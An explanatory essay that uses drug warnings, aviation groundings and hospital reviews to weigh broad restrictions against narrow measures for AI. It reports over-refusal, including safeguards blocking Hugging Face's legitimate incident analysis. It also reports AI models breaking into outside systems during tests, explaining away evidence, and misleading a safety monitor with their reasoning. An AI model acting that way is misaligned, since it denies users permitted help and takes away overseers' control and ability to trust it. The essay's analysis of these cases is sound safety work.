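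Some of the researchers on each side have a stake in the answer. Soumerai, Zhang and Lu reviewed research that included their own work, and two of the warning's three recent defenders contributed research to the FDA's original deliberations. Most of the data are also correlational, as Goodman and Storch note in their commentary *Duty to Warn* (2020). Goodman chaired the committee that recommended the warning.

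The claim that the boxed warning on antidepressants killed thousands of young people seems weak. But its defenders haven't shown that it saved anyone, and the lack of extra monitoring makes that less likely. Treatment probably fell for several years. How much that mattered depends on how well the drugs work, and Stone and colleagues estimate that about 85% of patients in trials for major depression got no benefit beyond a placebo effect. A restriction does little harm if what it discourages wasn't helping, so people who disagree about how well antidepressants work will also disagree about the warning.

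### Warnings that are usually wrong

Prescribing software can interrupt a doctor with safety alerts dozens of times a day. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Thomas Isaac and colleagues (2009) studied about 3.5 million electronic prescriptions from three American states and found that clinicians accepted only 9% of drug-interaction alerts. They accepted the most severe alerts only slightly more often than the mild ones.

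Safety specialists call this alert fatigue, and it is a fairly reasonable response to alerts that seldom matter. Saul Weingart and colleagues (2009) estimated that one system had to display 331 alerts to prevent a single case of harm, and that a tenth of the alerts accounted for 60% of the harm prevented. A doctor who dismisses every alert will rarely see harm result. But Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) reviewed a sample of overrides in outpatient care and judged only about half of them appropriate.

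One remedy is to make an alert hard to ignore. Brian Strom and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in 2010. When a doctor ordered warfarin together with an antibiotic that can make patients on warfarin bleed, the software almost completely blocked the order. Doctors dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

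If a chatbot added a crisis-line number to its reply to every sad message, most users would probably learn to skip it, including some who later needed it. Ending any conversation about suicide would be harder to ignore, but it could turn away someone asking for help.

### ChatGPT's mental-health restrictions

In April 2025 Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, four of them over suicides. OpenAI has denied responsibility for Raine's death, but when the first lawsuit appeared, it acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken over long conversations.

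That would have been a natural place for a targeted measure, and OpenAI said it was working on one, but it also changed ChatGPT for everyone. During August and September it added reminders to take breaks, made the model less willing to give direct answers to high-stakes personal questions, and began sending sensitive conversations to a different model from the one the user had chosen. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, describes users' complaints that OpenAI was moving them to GPT-5 without their consent or knowledge.

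On 14 October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems", according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users*. He said OpenAI now had better tools and could safely relax the restrictions in most cases.

Two weeks later OpenAI published estimates that, in a given week, about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Opponents of broad restrictions can argue that burdening everyone to protect 0.15% of users is excessive, while supporters can reply that few products have a million users a week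 who may be planning suicide. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are rare enough to be hard to measure. Because people move in and out of crisis, the share of users affected over a whole year is likely to be higher than in any one week.

### Restricting by age

OpenAI then began to focus its restrictions on teenagers. Under the plan Altman described in September 2025, ChatGPT would refuse to discuss suicide with a teenager even as part of a story, while an adult novelist could still get help writing such a scene. For this to work, ChatGPT has to know who is a teenager, and many teenagers don't give their real age.

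OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) describes a separate model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, using signals such as the stated age, the age of the account and the times of day when the person is active. If the model predicts that the user is a minor, or if the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT limits content such as graphic violence, sexual or romantic role-play and depictions of self-harm. Misclassified adults can prove their age by sending a selfie to an identity-verification company.

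In early 2026 the predictor was classifying about 12% of minors as adults, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Decoder summarised in March. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so about 12 million could have missed the protections. Keegan reports in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* that staff worried about this error because the company planned to offer erotica to adults. OpenAI's panel of outside wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan, and the company postponed it indefinitely.

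ChatGPT's age detection also makes the opposite error, treating adults as teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults found themselves in the teenage version and disliked having to hand over personal data to get out. Because OpenAI updates its predictions, it may move an adult's account into the restricted version after months of normal use. OpenAI's January announcement gave no rate for either error. With 700 million adult users, a false-positive rate of 1% would restrict seven million of them.

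OpenAI could miss fewer minors by restricting accounts on weaker evidence that the user is a minor, but it would then misclassify more adults. Age is also only a rough guide to who is vulnerable. Three of the four people whose suicides led to the November lawsuits were adults, and even with perfect age prediction, all three would have had the less restricted version.

In August 2026 OpenAI named the restricted version ChatGPT for Teens and added more parental controls. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, it automatically includes anyone who the system estimates is under 18 or who gives an age between 13 and 17. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Youth AI Safety Institute tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. In October it rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

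The model kept refusing explicit sexual role-play, but when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, no alert reached the parent. To refuse, the model only has to recognise a type of request, while an alert requires the system to detect that a child is in danger and then notify the right adult. The testers were looking for failures, and their institute is part of Common Sense Media, which campaigns for stricter rules on children's technology. Even so, the result suggests that the refusal, the simpler and broader protection, was more reliable than the alert.

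### How often models refuse harmless requests

Researchers call it over-refusal when a model declines a request that was safe to answer. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues built XSTest, an early test for over-refusal with 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright and partly refused another 22%.

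In 2024, Justin Cui and colleagues released a larger test, OR-Bench, for which they used language models to write 80,000 prompts that sound risky but aren't. Models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of almost 0.9 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). This suggests that many developers had reduced harmful answers partly by making their models more likely to refuse requests in general.

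Leading models have improved since then, at least on ordinary requests. In the safety reports for its 2025 models, Anthropic reported refusal rates well below 1% for harmless requests. These figures come from the company's own tests, and it has since replaced the models.

Measured refusal rates also depend heavily on the test prompts. A test of mostly easy requests will produce a low refusal rate even if the model refuses half of the questions that nurses ask about overdoses. The average can hide a severe restriction on a small group, just as a low average failure rate can hide a serious failure. Refusal rates also don't count users who get vague, watered-down answers or who have stopped asking.

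### Safeguards that hindered defenders

Hugging Face, the AI company that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026, ran into over-refusal while investigating the attack. Its security team wanted AI models to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. The team first tried leading commercial models, but the analysis required submitting large amounts of the attacker's commands and code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

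Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the safeguards could not tell an incident responder from an attacker. According to Fortune (2026), the company said in a later report that Anthropic's Opus and Fable models had "refused a large part of that work". The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers.

SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) reports that OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on the models behind the break-in to measure how well they could hack. In this case, safeguards slowed down the victim but did nothing to stop the attacker.

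The delay doesn't seem to have been disastrous. Hugging Face finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days, and using its own computers kept stolen passwords away from outside companies. But Hugging Face is an AI company with the staff and hardware to run a large model at short notice. A hospital or a small business might have had nothing to switch to.

Hugging Face added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and advised other defenders to have their own model ready before an attack. Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, told SecureWorld that the real problem was the lack of a verified route for legitimate responders. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme only after the attack. One incident also can't show how many attackers the same safeguards stopped that month, because blocked attempts leave little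 public trace.

### The case for restricting everyone

A broad restriction can work before anyone understands the cause. In 1982, seven people around Chicago died after taking Tylenol capsules that someone had filled with poison. The manufacturer recalled about 31 million bottles across the United States, nearly all of them harmless. Nobody has established who did it, so a measure that depended on identifying the culprit still could not be taken. The recall caused customers little trouble because they could buy another painkiller. It would have been much harder to justify for a drug with no substitute.

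Developers may also have to act on an explanation that turns out to be incomplete. Anthropic took until September 2026 to correct its July account of why its models had broken into outside systems. Acting only on the July account would have fixed a faulty connection but left the models' habit of explaining away evidence in place. Stopping all such tests until the investigation ended would have worked under either explanation.

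A broad restriction also doesn't depend on people noticing a danger in time. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA let the fleet keep flying and ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond if the same fault occurred. Its analysts estimated that, without a permanent fix, about 15 more could crash over the fleet's lifetime. The narrow measure worked only if a surprised crew recognised the fault within seconds. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the fleet.

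The difficulty with chatbots is recognising which users are in danger. If 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning, a detector that catches 90% of them will miss 120,000. Other users in danger show no signs. Stone and colleagues report that, in the last year of their lives, roughly 70% of people who die by suicide don't use a mental-health service and over a third don't see any health-care provider. They argue from this that prescribing habits can't have much effect on the national suicide rate. The same figures are a good reason for protections that don't depend on identifying who is at risk.

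These arguments are strongest when the possible harm is irreversible, the cause is unknown and people can manage without the restricted feature for a while. They are weaker if users can go elsewhere. Hugging Face's team replaced the blocked models with an unblocked one, and people with worse intentions can do the same. According to SecureWorld, the security company ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face's site that their makers advertise as free of safeguards. Users had downloaded them 22 million times in 30 days. ThreatDown sells security products, so it has an interest in alarming figures, but a user turned away from one chatbot clearly has alternatives, some with no protections.

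Broad restrictions can also outlast the reasons for them. In 2009 the FDA put a boxed warning about serious psychiatric side effects on bupropion, an antidepressant also prescribed to help people stop smoking. It removed that warning in 2016, after a large trial found no increase in serious effects compared with a placebo. *FDA Issues Removal of Suicidal Behavior and Ideation Warning From GLP-1 RAs* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the agency asked the makers of a newer group of weight-loss drugs to remove label warnings about suicidal thoughts, again because it had found no increased risk.

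The FDA could gather that evidence because doctors kept prescribing the drugs. A developer whose model refuses a whole subject gets no new evidence from real use about whether the model could now handle it safely. The developer has to run tests to find out, and may feel little urgency to do so once the complaints have stopped.

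## Deciding how wide the measure should be

A developer can compare a broad restriction with a narrow measure by estimating how much harm each would prevent and how many people each would burden. The estimates will be rough, but writing them down at least shows which ones the decision depends on.

### A formula for comparing the options

The comparison needs these quantities:

- p is the share of users at risk.
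- H is the average harm an at-risk user would suffer if the developer did nothing.
- c is the cost to each person a measure touches, in the same units as H.
- q is the share of users the narrow measure touches. The broad one touches everybody.
- e_broad and e_narrow are the shares of the total harm that each option prevents.

Averaged over all users, the broad option prevents pH × e_broad of harm and costs c. The narrow option prevents pH × e_narrow and costs cq. The broad option is therefore better if

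pH × e_broad − c > pH × e_narrow − cq

which rearranges to

pH(e_broad − e_narrow) > c(1 − q)

The left side is the extra harm the broad option prevents, and the right side is the burden on people whom only the broad option affects.

### An illustrative case

Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 1,500 (0.15%) are at risk. The 0.15% is OpenAI's estimate of the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of possible suicidal planning in a given week. The other figures are invented. The developer's detector catches 90% of the people at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

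1. The detector flags 1,350 of the 1,500 people at risk and misses 150.
2. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, which is 9,985 people.
3. In total it flags 11,335 people, so q is about 0.011. Only 12% of them are at risk, because a small error rate among nearly a million people produces far more flags than a high success rate among 1,500.

If each option fully protects everyone it touches, e_broad is 1 and e_narrow is 0.9. Then the broad option wins if

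0.0015 × H × 0.1 > c × 0.989

or when H is more than roughly 6,600 times c. The same number comes from counting people. The broad option protects 150 more users and burdens 988,665 more, which is about 6,600 people for each extra person protected.

The narrow measure is better than doing nothing once H exceeds about 8 times c, and the broad one is better than doing nothing once H exceeds about 670 times c. So if H is 2,000 times c, the broad restriction does more good than harm, but the narrow measure does better still, which a developer will miss by checking only whether the broad restriction helped.

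### What reverses the result

The result can change if the harm is catastrophic. Suppose the restriction takes one minute of each user's time. The broad option is then better only if the average at-risk user would otherwise lose more than 6,600 minutes, or about 110 hours. Someone who dies 40 years early loses about 21 million minutes. If one at-risk user in 1,000 would die without protection, the average loss, H, is about 21,000 minutes and the broad option is better. If the figure is one in 10,000, the narrow option is better.

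The break-even point is about one death per 3,200 people at risk. With 1,500 people at risk, that is about half a death, and no incident review could measure a rate that low. In cases like this, the answer depends on a number nobody knows, so the developer can't rely on the formula alone and has to decide how cautious to be.

Changing the other assumptions one at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | The broad option wins if H exceeds |
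|---|---|
| None | 6,600c |
| The detector catches 50% of people at risk, not 90% | 1,300c |
| The detector wrongly flags 20% of other users, not 1% | 5,300c |
| There is a 40% chance that reviewers have the wrong cause, so that the narrow measure prevents nothing | 1,400c |
| 30% of the people either measure touches move to an unprotected service | 9,400c |
| 15 users are at risk, not 1,500 | 660,000c |

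Missed cases matter much more here than false positives. Even a detector that wrongly flags a fifth of users burdens far fewer people than a restriction on everyone. Doubt about the cause has nearly as large an effect as a poor detector, so it is better to finish the investigation before relying on a narrow measure.

False positives matter more if being flagged is worse than the broad restriction. The formula uses the same c for both, but a broad measure might add a line of text to some answers, while a narrow one might lock the flagged person's account. If being flagged is more than 88 times as burdensome as the broad restriction, the narrow measure imposes a larger total burden. In this example it also prevents less harm, so the broad measure is better for any value of H.

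e_broad may also fall below e_narrow if a broad restriction annoys many at-risk users into leaving for a service with no protections. Then no amount of harm justifies the broad option, and a higher H makes it a worse choice.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula adds up small harms to many people, so their total can outweigh a large harm to one. Some philosophers reject this. T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped in severe pain under equipment at a television station during a World Cup match. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast. Scanlon argued that they should free him however many people are watching, because no single viewer loses anything comparable.

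By that reasoning, a million lost minutes should not outweigh even a small number of deaths. But the argument supports broad restrictions only when everyone else's loss is small. If a restriction stops a nurse from finding out how to treat an overdose, someone harmed by it also has a serious claim, and an average loss of one minute does not reflect that.

An average also doesn't show who gets flagged. A detector may repeatedly flag the same people by mistake, such as those who write in a second language or whose job involves grim subjects. Two detectors with the same error rate have the same q, even if one is much less fair than the other.

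Consent also matters. An adult who understands and accepts a risk has a stronger claim to be left alone than a child does, but people outside the service haven't accepted any risk. When Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project during a test, the project's maintainer had no say in whether the test went ahead. H has to include harm to people like the maintainer, and users' willingness to take risks doesn't justify that harm.

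Finally, a detector has to examine every user's conversations to flag a few users. The 988,665 users in the example who never notice the narrow measure still have software scanning their conversations for signs of crisis. Some of them would prefer a cruder rule that didn't require scanning.

### When each width makes sense

Developers will often have to choose before they have any of these numbers. They can still ask which way the circumstances point:

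| | Favours a narrow measure | Favours a broad measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Replays or other strong evidence support one explanation | Several explanations remain possible |
| Trigger | The system can recognise the dangerous situation before harm occurs | The situation looks like ordinary use until it is too late |
| Harm | People can undo it or receive compensation | It is irreversible or could spread |
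| Time | The next failure is probably months away | The next failure could happen tomorrow |
| Adversary | Nobody is trying to get around the measure | People are looking for its edges |

When there is an adversary, e_narrow won't stay at the value the developer measured. Hospitals locked up potassium chloride to prevent accidents, so no one was adapting to the measure. But people who want a model to do something harmful will try different approaches and tell each other what works, so a detector that catches 90% of cases in testing may catch 50% a month later. A broad restriction gives them fewer gaps to look for, but it does less against people who can use another model.

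The rows can conflict. A failure might have a well-understood cause and an obvious trigger but do irreversible harm, in which case it is worth returning to the formula, even if its inputs are guesses. The answers also change during an investigation. On the first day nobody knows the cause, so e_narrow is low and a broad measure may be right. Six weeks later, reviewers may have confirmed the cause and built a decent detector, and the same formula with the same H may favour the narrow option.

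This is the argument for a temporary hold, a broad restriction that a developer or regulator imposes while working out a narrower one. Aviation regulators do this when they ground aircraft, and two groundings of the Boeing 737 MAX show how much a hold's timing and scope matter.

### How the FAA weighs a grounding

In urgent cases, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acts on a quick review and does the full analysis afterwards, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022). When there is more time, FAA engineers multiply the number of failures they expect by the probability that a failure leads to an accident and by the number of people an accident would kill.

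A revised draft of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, published for comment in 2025, compares the results with two kinds of limit. The limit for a whole fleet of large aircraft is three expected deaths while airlines wait for a permanent fix, or one if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic accident on a passenger flight.

The other limit protects the individual passenger. If the risk of death exceeds one in a million per flight hour, the FAA should consider urgent action. If it exceeds one in 100,000, the aircraft shouldn't carry passengers for any period, however few are on board. This partly addresses the fairness problem, because a very high risk to a small group is unacceptable even when the total is low. The limits are guidelines, and officials may depart from them.

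### The 737 MAX: a hold that came too late

The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. It relied on a single sensor. On 29 October 2018, the sensor on a Lion Air flight gave a false reading, the software repeatedly forced the nose down, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The FAA chose a narrow measure, the directive reminding crews how to respond, while Boeing redesigned the software. That December, FAA engineers estimated that without a permanent fix, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have 15 or more further crashes over 30 years, killing more than 2,900 people (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020). The FAA expected a fix by July 2019.

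A rough calculation may help explain why the agency was willing to wait. If 2,900 deaths are spread evenly over the aircraft and the years, the rate is about 0.02 deaths per aircraft per year. At that rate, waiting seven months with the 387 aircraft in service by March 2019 would mean four or five expected deaths, or about a one-in-40 chance of a crash. Officials may have found that risk tolerable, but it would exceed the fleet limit in the 2025 draft and is more than four times the limit that applies after a first catastrophe.

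The estimate also assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly. There was already some reason to doubt this. In 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to react to the fault in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. FAA guidance assumes a reaction time of about four seconds. The committee's staff found no record that Boeing had told the FAA about the test. If one pilot in ten would fail to respond properly, the chance of a crash before July rises from one in 40 to about one in five.

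The National Academies later criticised the FAA for basing such decisions on a single best estimate. They suggested that when plausible values fall on both sides of the limit, officials should either gather more data or rely more on safety margins and backups. In this case the backup was the pilots, whose performance was itself the uncertain value.

The second crash, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, happened in similar circumstances. By 12 March, China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and others had grounded the aircraft. That evening the FAA's acting head said its review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The next day Boeing showed the agency that the two flights had followed similar paths and that a part from the wreckage suggested MCAS had been active. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon.

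Foreign regulators and the FAA had much the same evidence on 12 March. The FAA wanted data showing that the aircraft was unsafe before it would ground it, while the foreign regulators wanted data showing that it was safe before they would let it keep flying. The foreign regulators' approach was much easier to defend after a new model had crashed twice in five months, killing everyone on board both times.

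The previous autumn's decision is harder to judge fairly, because the second crash makes it look worse. The FAA's administrator told Congress that the agency hadn't really known the root cause after the Lion Air crash. The committee's staff, who worked for its Democratic majority, replied that the FAA already knew MCAS had played a part. But if the administrator was right, the FAA had reason to choose a wider measure, because reminding pilots of one procedure helps only if it is the right procedure for the fault.

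### What the long grounding cost and found

In November 2018 a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the software fix might take about six weeks. The grounding lasted 20 months, which Levin (2020) describes as the longest of any jetliner in American history. Boeing's shares lost half their value in that time, though the pandemic caused some of the fall.

A hold in November 2018 might have lasted just as long, and it would have been expensive for airlines that had done nothing wrong. But it would have grounded about 240 aircraft instead of 387, because Boeing delivered nearly 150 between the two crashes. Because the FAA waited, 157 people died in the second crash, and the grounding it had hoped to avoid happened anyway.

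During the grounding, Boeing and the FAA found other faults. Some electrical wires ran too close together, which created a remote risk that a pilot could lose control. A flight computer fault that didn't involve MCAS could have moved the tail surfaces unexpectedly, as MCAS had. Boeing also found rags, tools and other debris in about half of the undelivered aircraft it inspected. A quick repair to MCAS would have left at least some of these problems in place. But inspectors would probably find a few defects in any aircraft they examined this closely, so the discoveries don't prove that every month of the grounding was necessary.

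On 18 November 2020, the FAA replaced the hold with narrower requirements. Its *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) lifted the hold immediately for newly certified aircraft. A new directive required specific corrections to each aircraft already in the American fleet before it could fly again. Airlines also had to retrain their pilots and carry out maintenance. Aircraft therefore returned to service gradually, and an airline that finished the work early did not have to wait for the others.

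### The door plug: a hold with a narrow boundary

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 six minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills the space for an emergency exit that the airline doesn't need. CBS News reports that 177 people were on board and eight had minor injuries. Investigators found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing.

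The FAA grounded aircraft the next day, long before anyone had explained the missing bolts. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024), issued by the FAA, covers only 737-9s with the plug installed, not every 737 MAX. It affected 144 American aircraft, each of which could fly again after an inspection of up to eight hours and any necessary repairs. The directive made an exception for unpressurised flights, which have no cabin pressure to push a loose plug out. An airline might use such a flight to move an empty aircraft to a repair base.

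The FAA could act this narrowly because airlines knew which aircraft had the plug and mechanics could see whether the bolts were there. In 2019 the dangerous software, MCAS, was on every 737 MAX, and no inspection could show which aircraft would get the next false reading. The grounding therefore covered them all. Like the narrower measure, it applied only to aircraft with the suspect part, so thousands of older 737s without MCAS kept flying.

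The boundary drawn in 2024 still turned out to be slightly too narrow. Later in January the FAA told airlines that an older model, the 737-900ER, had an identical plug, and that some operators had found problems with the bolts. The agency encouraged visual inspections but did not ground the older aircraft. They had flown for years without losing a plug, so a lighter measure was reasonable.

Inspections were also more complicated than the directive suggested. Alaska Airlines cleared 18 of its 65 aircraft because it had recently examined their plugs during heavy maintenance, according to Flightradar24. It soon withdrew them again while it waited for the FAA to settle the inspection method. The aircraft began returning to service about three weeks after the accident.

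Checking bolts protected passengers from immediate danger but did not explain why the bolts were missing. In 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, blamed inadequate training, guidance and oversight at Boeing. The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* describes how none of the workers who specialised in these plugs was on duty when someone closed this one. Nobody properly recorded the work, so no quality inspection followed. The same weakness could have caused a different defect in another part of another aircraft, which a hold on one type of door plug would not have caught. The FAA had called its directive an interim action, and in January 2024 it also stopped Boeing from increasing 737 MAX production.

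### Holds on AI systems

An AI developer can impose a hold much faster than the FAA can. The developer may be able to switch off a tool, stop a type of test or go back to an earlier version of a model within hours. OpenAI went back to an earlier version when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and users lost little because that version was still available.

The door-plug case suggests limiting the measure to the suspect component, then looking for the same component elsewhere. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests built by one outside company, so Anthropic could have suspended that company's tests and left the rest running. That would have dealt with the faulty connection, but it would not have prevented the attack during the UK AI Security Institute's test, where Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access. When investigators suspect both the set-up and the model,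 a hold has to cover both until they can rule one out.

A hold also needs conditions for ending it, preferably written on the day it starts. The door-plug directive ended the hold on each aircraft once it passed an inspection. Without such a condition, a hold can become permanent because nobody has the job of lifting it, or end early because customers are complaining.

Many holds will turn out to have been unnecessary, but that doesn't make them mistakes. Suppose suspending a feature for a week does a twentieth as much harm as another incident would. If the hold would reliably prevent that incident, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of an incident that week is above 5%. At 5%, 19 out of 20 holds would prevent nothing. After several of these, managers will be tempted to skip the next one, so it helps to agree on the threshold before an incident happens.

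## Designing a narrow measure that holds

A hold gives a developer time to build a narrower measure. Hospitals have decades of experience with this step, but after weeks of investigation, their reviewers often recommend little more than a training session.

A surgical team at an American hospital left a sponge inside a patient. The reviewers concluded that the sponge-counting policy was "effective as written despite this occurrence", named human error as a factor, and proposed re-emphasising the policy at a staff meeting (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017, *Our current approach to root cause analysis*). The hospital reviewed 25 cases of objects left inside patients between 2001 and 2008, and new cases kept occurring throughout.

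### The action hierarchy

Safety specialists rank remedies by how much they rely on people remembering to do the right thing. A widely used ranking, the action hierarchy, comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs and has three levels. IHI's *Patient Safety Essentials Toolkit* (2019), from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, applies it to a patient who slid off a chair while nurses were washing him in the shower:

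| Strength | Typical actions | For the shower |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Changes to the building, equipment that prevents the error, simpler processes | A shower chair with secure straps |
| Intermediate | Checklists, more staff, software changes | Identify patients likely to fall and have extra staff help them |
| Weaker | Training, new policies, warnings, double checks | Retrain nurses in the showering procedure |

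A strap still works when the ward is short of staff and the nurse is new. Training only works if staff apply it every time, and its effect disappears when trained staff leave. IHI advises at least one strong or intermediate action for each cause, and accepts weaker ones until something better is ready.

### What hospitals actually recommend

In *Our first review*, Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020) examined all 214 reports on serious incidents from Hong Kong's 43 public hospitals and institutes over two years. Using the hierarchy, they rated 18 of the 760 recommendations as strong (2%), 116 as medium (15%) and 626 as weak (82%). Training and education made up 61% of the total. Only two recommendations were forcing functions or similar engineering controls. The two main reviewers' first classifications agreed only moderately (0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but weak recommendations outnumber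 strong ones by too much for these disagreements to matter much.

Part of the reason is how the hospitals explained the incidents. Many reports concluded that staff had violated a policy when they had apparently just forgotten a step. A reviewer who doesn't ask why staff forgot the step will naturally recommend a reminder. In one case, unclear communication contributed to a wrong dose of an antibiotic. The report didn't explain what had been unclear, and recommended discussing the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting.

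Kellogg and colleagues studied 302 reviews from one 750-bed teaching hospital. Only 106 of the reviews proposed any solutions. Of the 499 solutions proposed, 20% were training, 19.6% were changes to a process and 15.2% reinforced an existing policy. Changes to the physical environment, the type most likely to count as strong, made up 4.8%.

A wider review, *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023), combined 11 studies covering 171 hospitals and reached a similar result. Of the recommendations that fitted the hierarchy, 6.8% were strong and 65% were weak. Strong ones made up only 4.9% of all 4,579 recommendations, partly because 14% were too vague to classify. The review includes both the Hong Kong study and Kellogg's, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

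Weak actions are also easier to finish. *Putting the 'Action' in RCA2* tracked 148 corrective actions at an American medical centre, of which 10.1% were strong and 56.8% weak. Staff completed 97.6% of the weak actions but only 80.6% of the intermediate ones. A manager judged on closing actions therefore has a reason to prefer weak ones, such as training sessions. *Experience feedback committees* (François, Lecoanet and colleagues, 2018) found that only 26% of the 206 actions that committees chose at a French hospital had a deadline.

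There is only thin evidence that strong actions prevent recurrence and weak ones don't. Lea and colleagues point out that hospitals adopted these hierarchies mostly from other industries, with little testing, and that none of the 11 studies comprehensively tracked whether incidents happened again. The ranking is also crude. IHI lists computer alerts for drug interactions as an intermediate action, although doctors often override them. Still, the reasoning behind the hierarchy is sound, and the sponge example illustrates the risk of relying on reminders.

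### Ranking measures for AI

Nearly every safety measure for an AI system is software, and the hospital hierarchy mostly puts software in the middle. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a measure still works when the model behaves badly. A network block still works then, but an instruction to stay off the network is more like a memo to staff, because it works only if the model follows it.

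The comparison with staff is loose, because a developer can retrain every copy of a model at once and doesn't lose that training through turnover. Any ranking of AI measures is therefore a judgement about how they work, based on even less data about recurrence than hospitals have.

A narrow measure, whether weak or strong, also needs a boundary that the system can recognise. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government imposed export controls that required the company to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, almost three weeks later.

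### Removing a permission or repairing the environment

The strongest option is to make the harmful action impossible or harmless. In the case of the imaginary clinic whose agent deleted 40 blood test appointments, the supplier could limit the agent to five deletions an hour, which would affect only staff who need bulk deletions. Or it could keep deleted bookings recoverable for a month, which would burden almost nobody.

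The limit has to be in software that the agent can't change. Telling a model in its prompt that it has no internet access, as happened in Anthropic's four break-ins, doesn't block its access.

A narrow measure usually fails because there is another way to do the same thing. A limit of five bookings per request would be useless if the agent could make eight requests in a row, which is why the example uses an hourly limit. An agent with database access might not need the calendar tool. Removing potassium chloride from the wards had the same weakness, since a vial could still reach a patient from the pharmacy.

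People may also restore the permission because work is slower without it. And a repair protects only the environment that somebody repaired.

### A check before one kind of action

If the agent needs the permission, the developer can have software pause the agent before a particular action and either apply a rule or ask a person. The clinic's staff ignored confirmation requests because there were so many. If the agent asked only before deleting more than five bookings, staff might see one request a week and would be more likely to read it. The request should also include the information they need to decide. Asking "Delete 52 bookings, including 40 blood tests?" would probably have prevented the incident, while asking "Delete test bookings?" would not.

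The check affects only people who use that action, but it can harm them if they can't override it. The near-total block on ordering warfarin with a particular antibiotic changed what doctors did but also delayed treatment for four patients. Allowing an override that requires a reason and leaves a record is safer when delay can hurt someone.

Some developers use an AI model as the checker, which scales better than asking people. But the agent's written reasoning can mislead the checker, as Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors. The checker should therefore judge what the agent is about to do before reading the agent's explanation, if it reads the explanation at all.

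### A classifier for one kind of content

Permissions and checks work well for actions, but a chatbot can do harm just by answering a question. To prevent this, developers use classifiers, smaller AI systems that scan a conversation for a particular kind of content.

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its constitutional classifiers, which mainly guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company writes a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what is allowed. For instance, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. Anthropic then produces artificial examples based on the rules and trains the classifier on them. To change what is allowed, it can rewrite the rules and retrain the classifier.

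The first version, from 2025, cut the success rate of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The replacement adds about 1% to computing costs, and in a month of real use it refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

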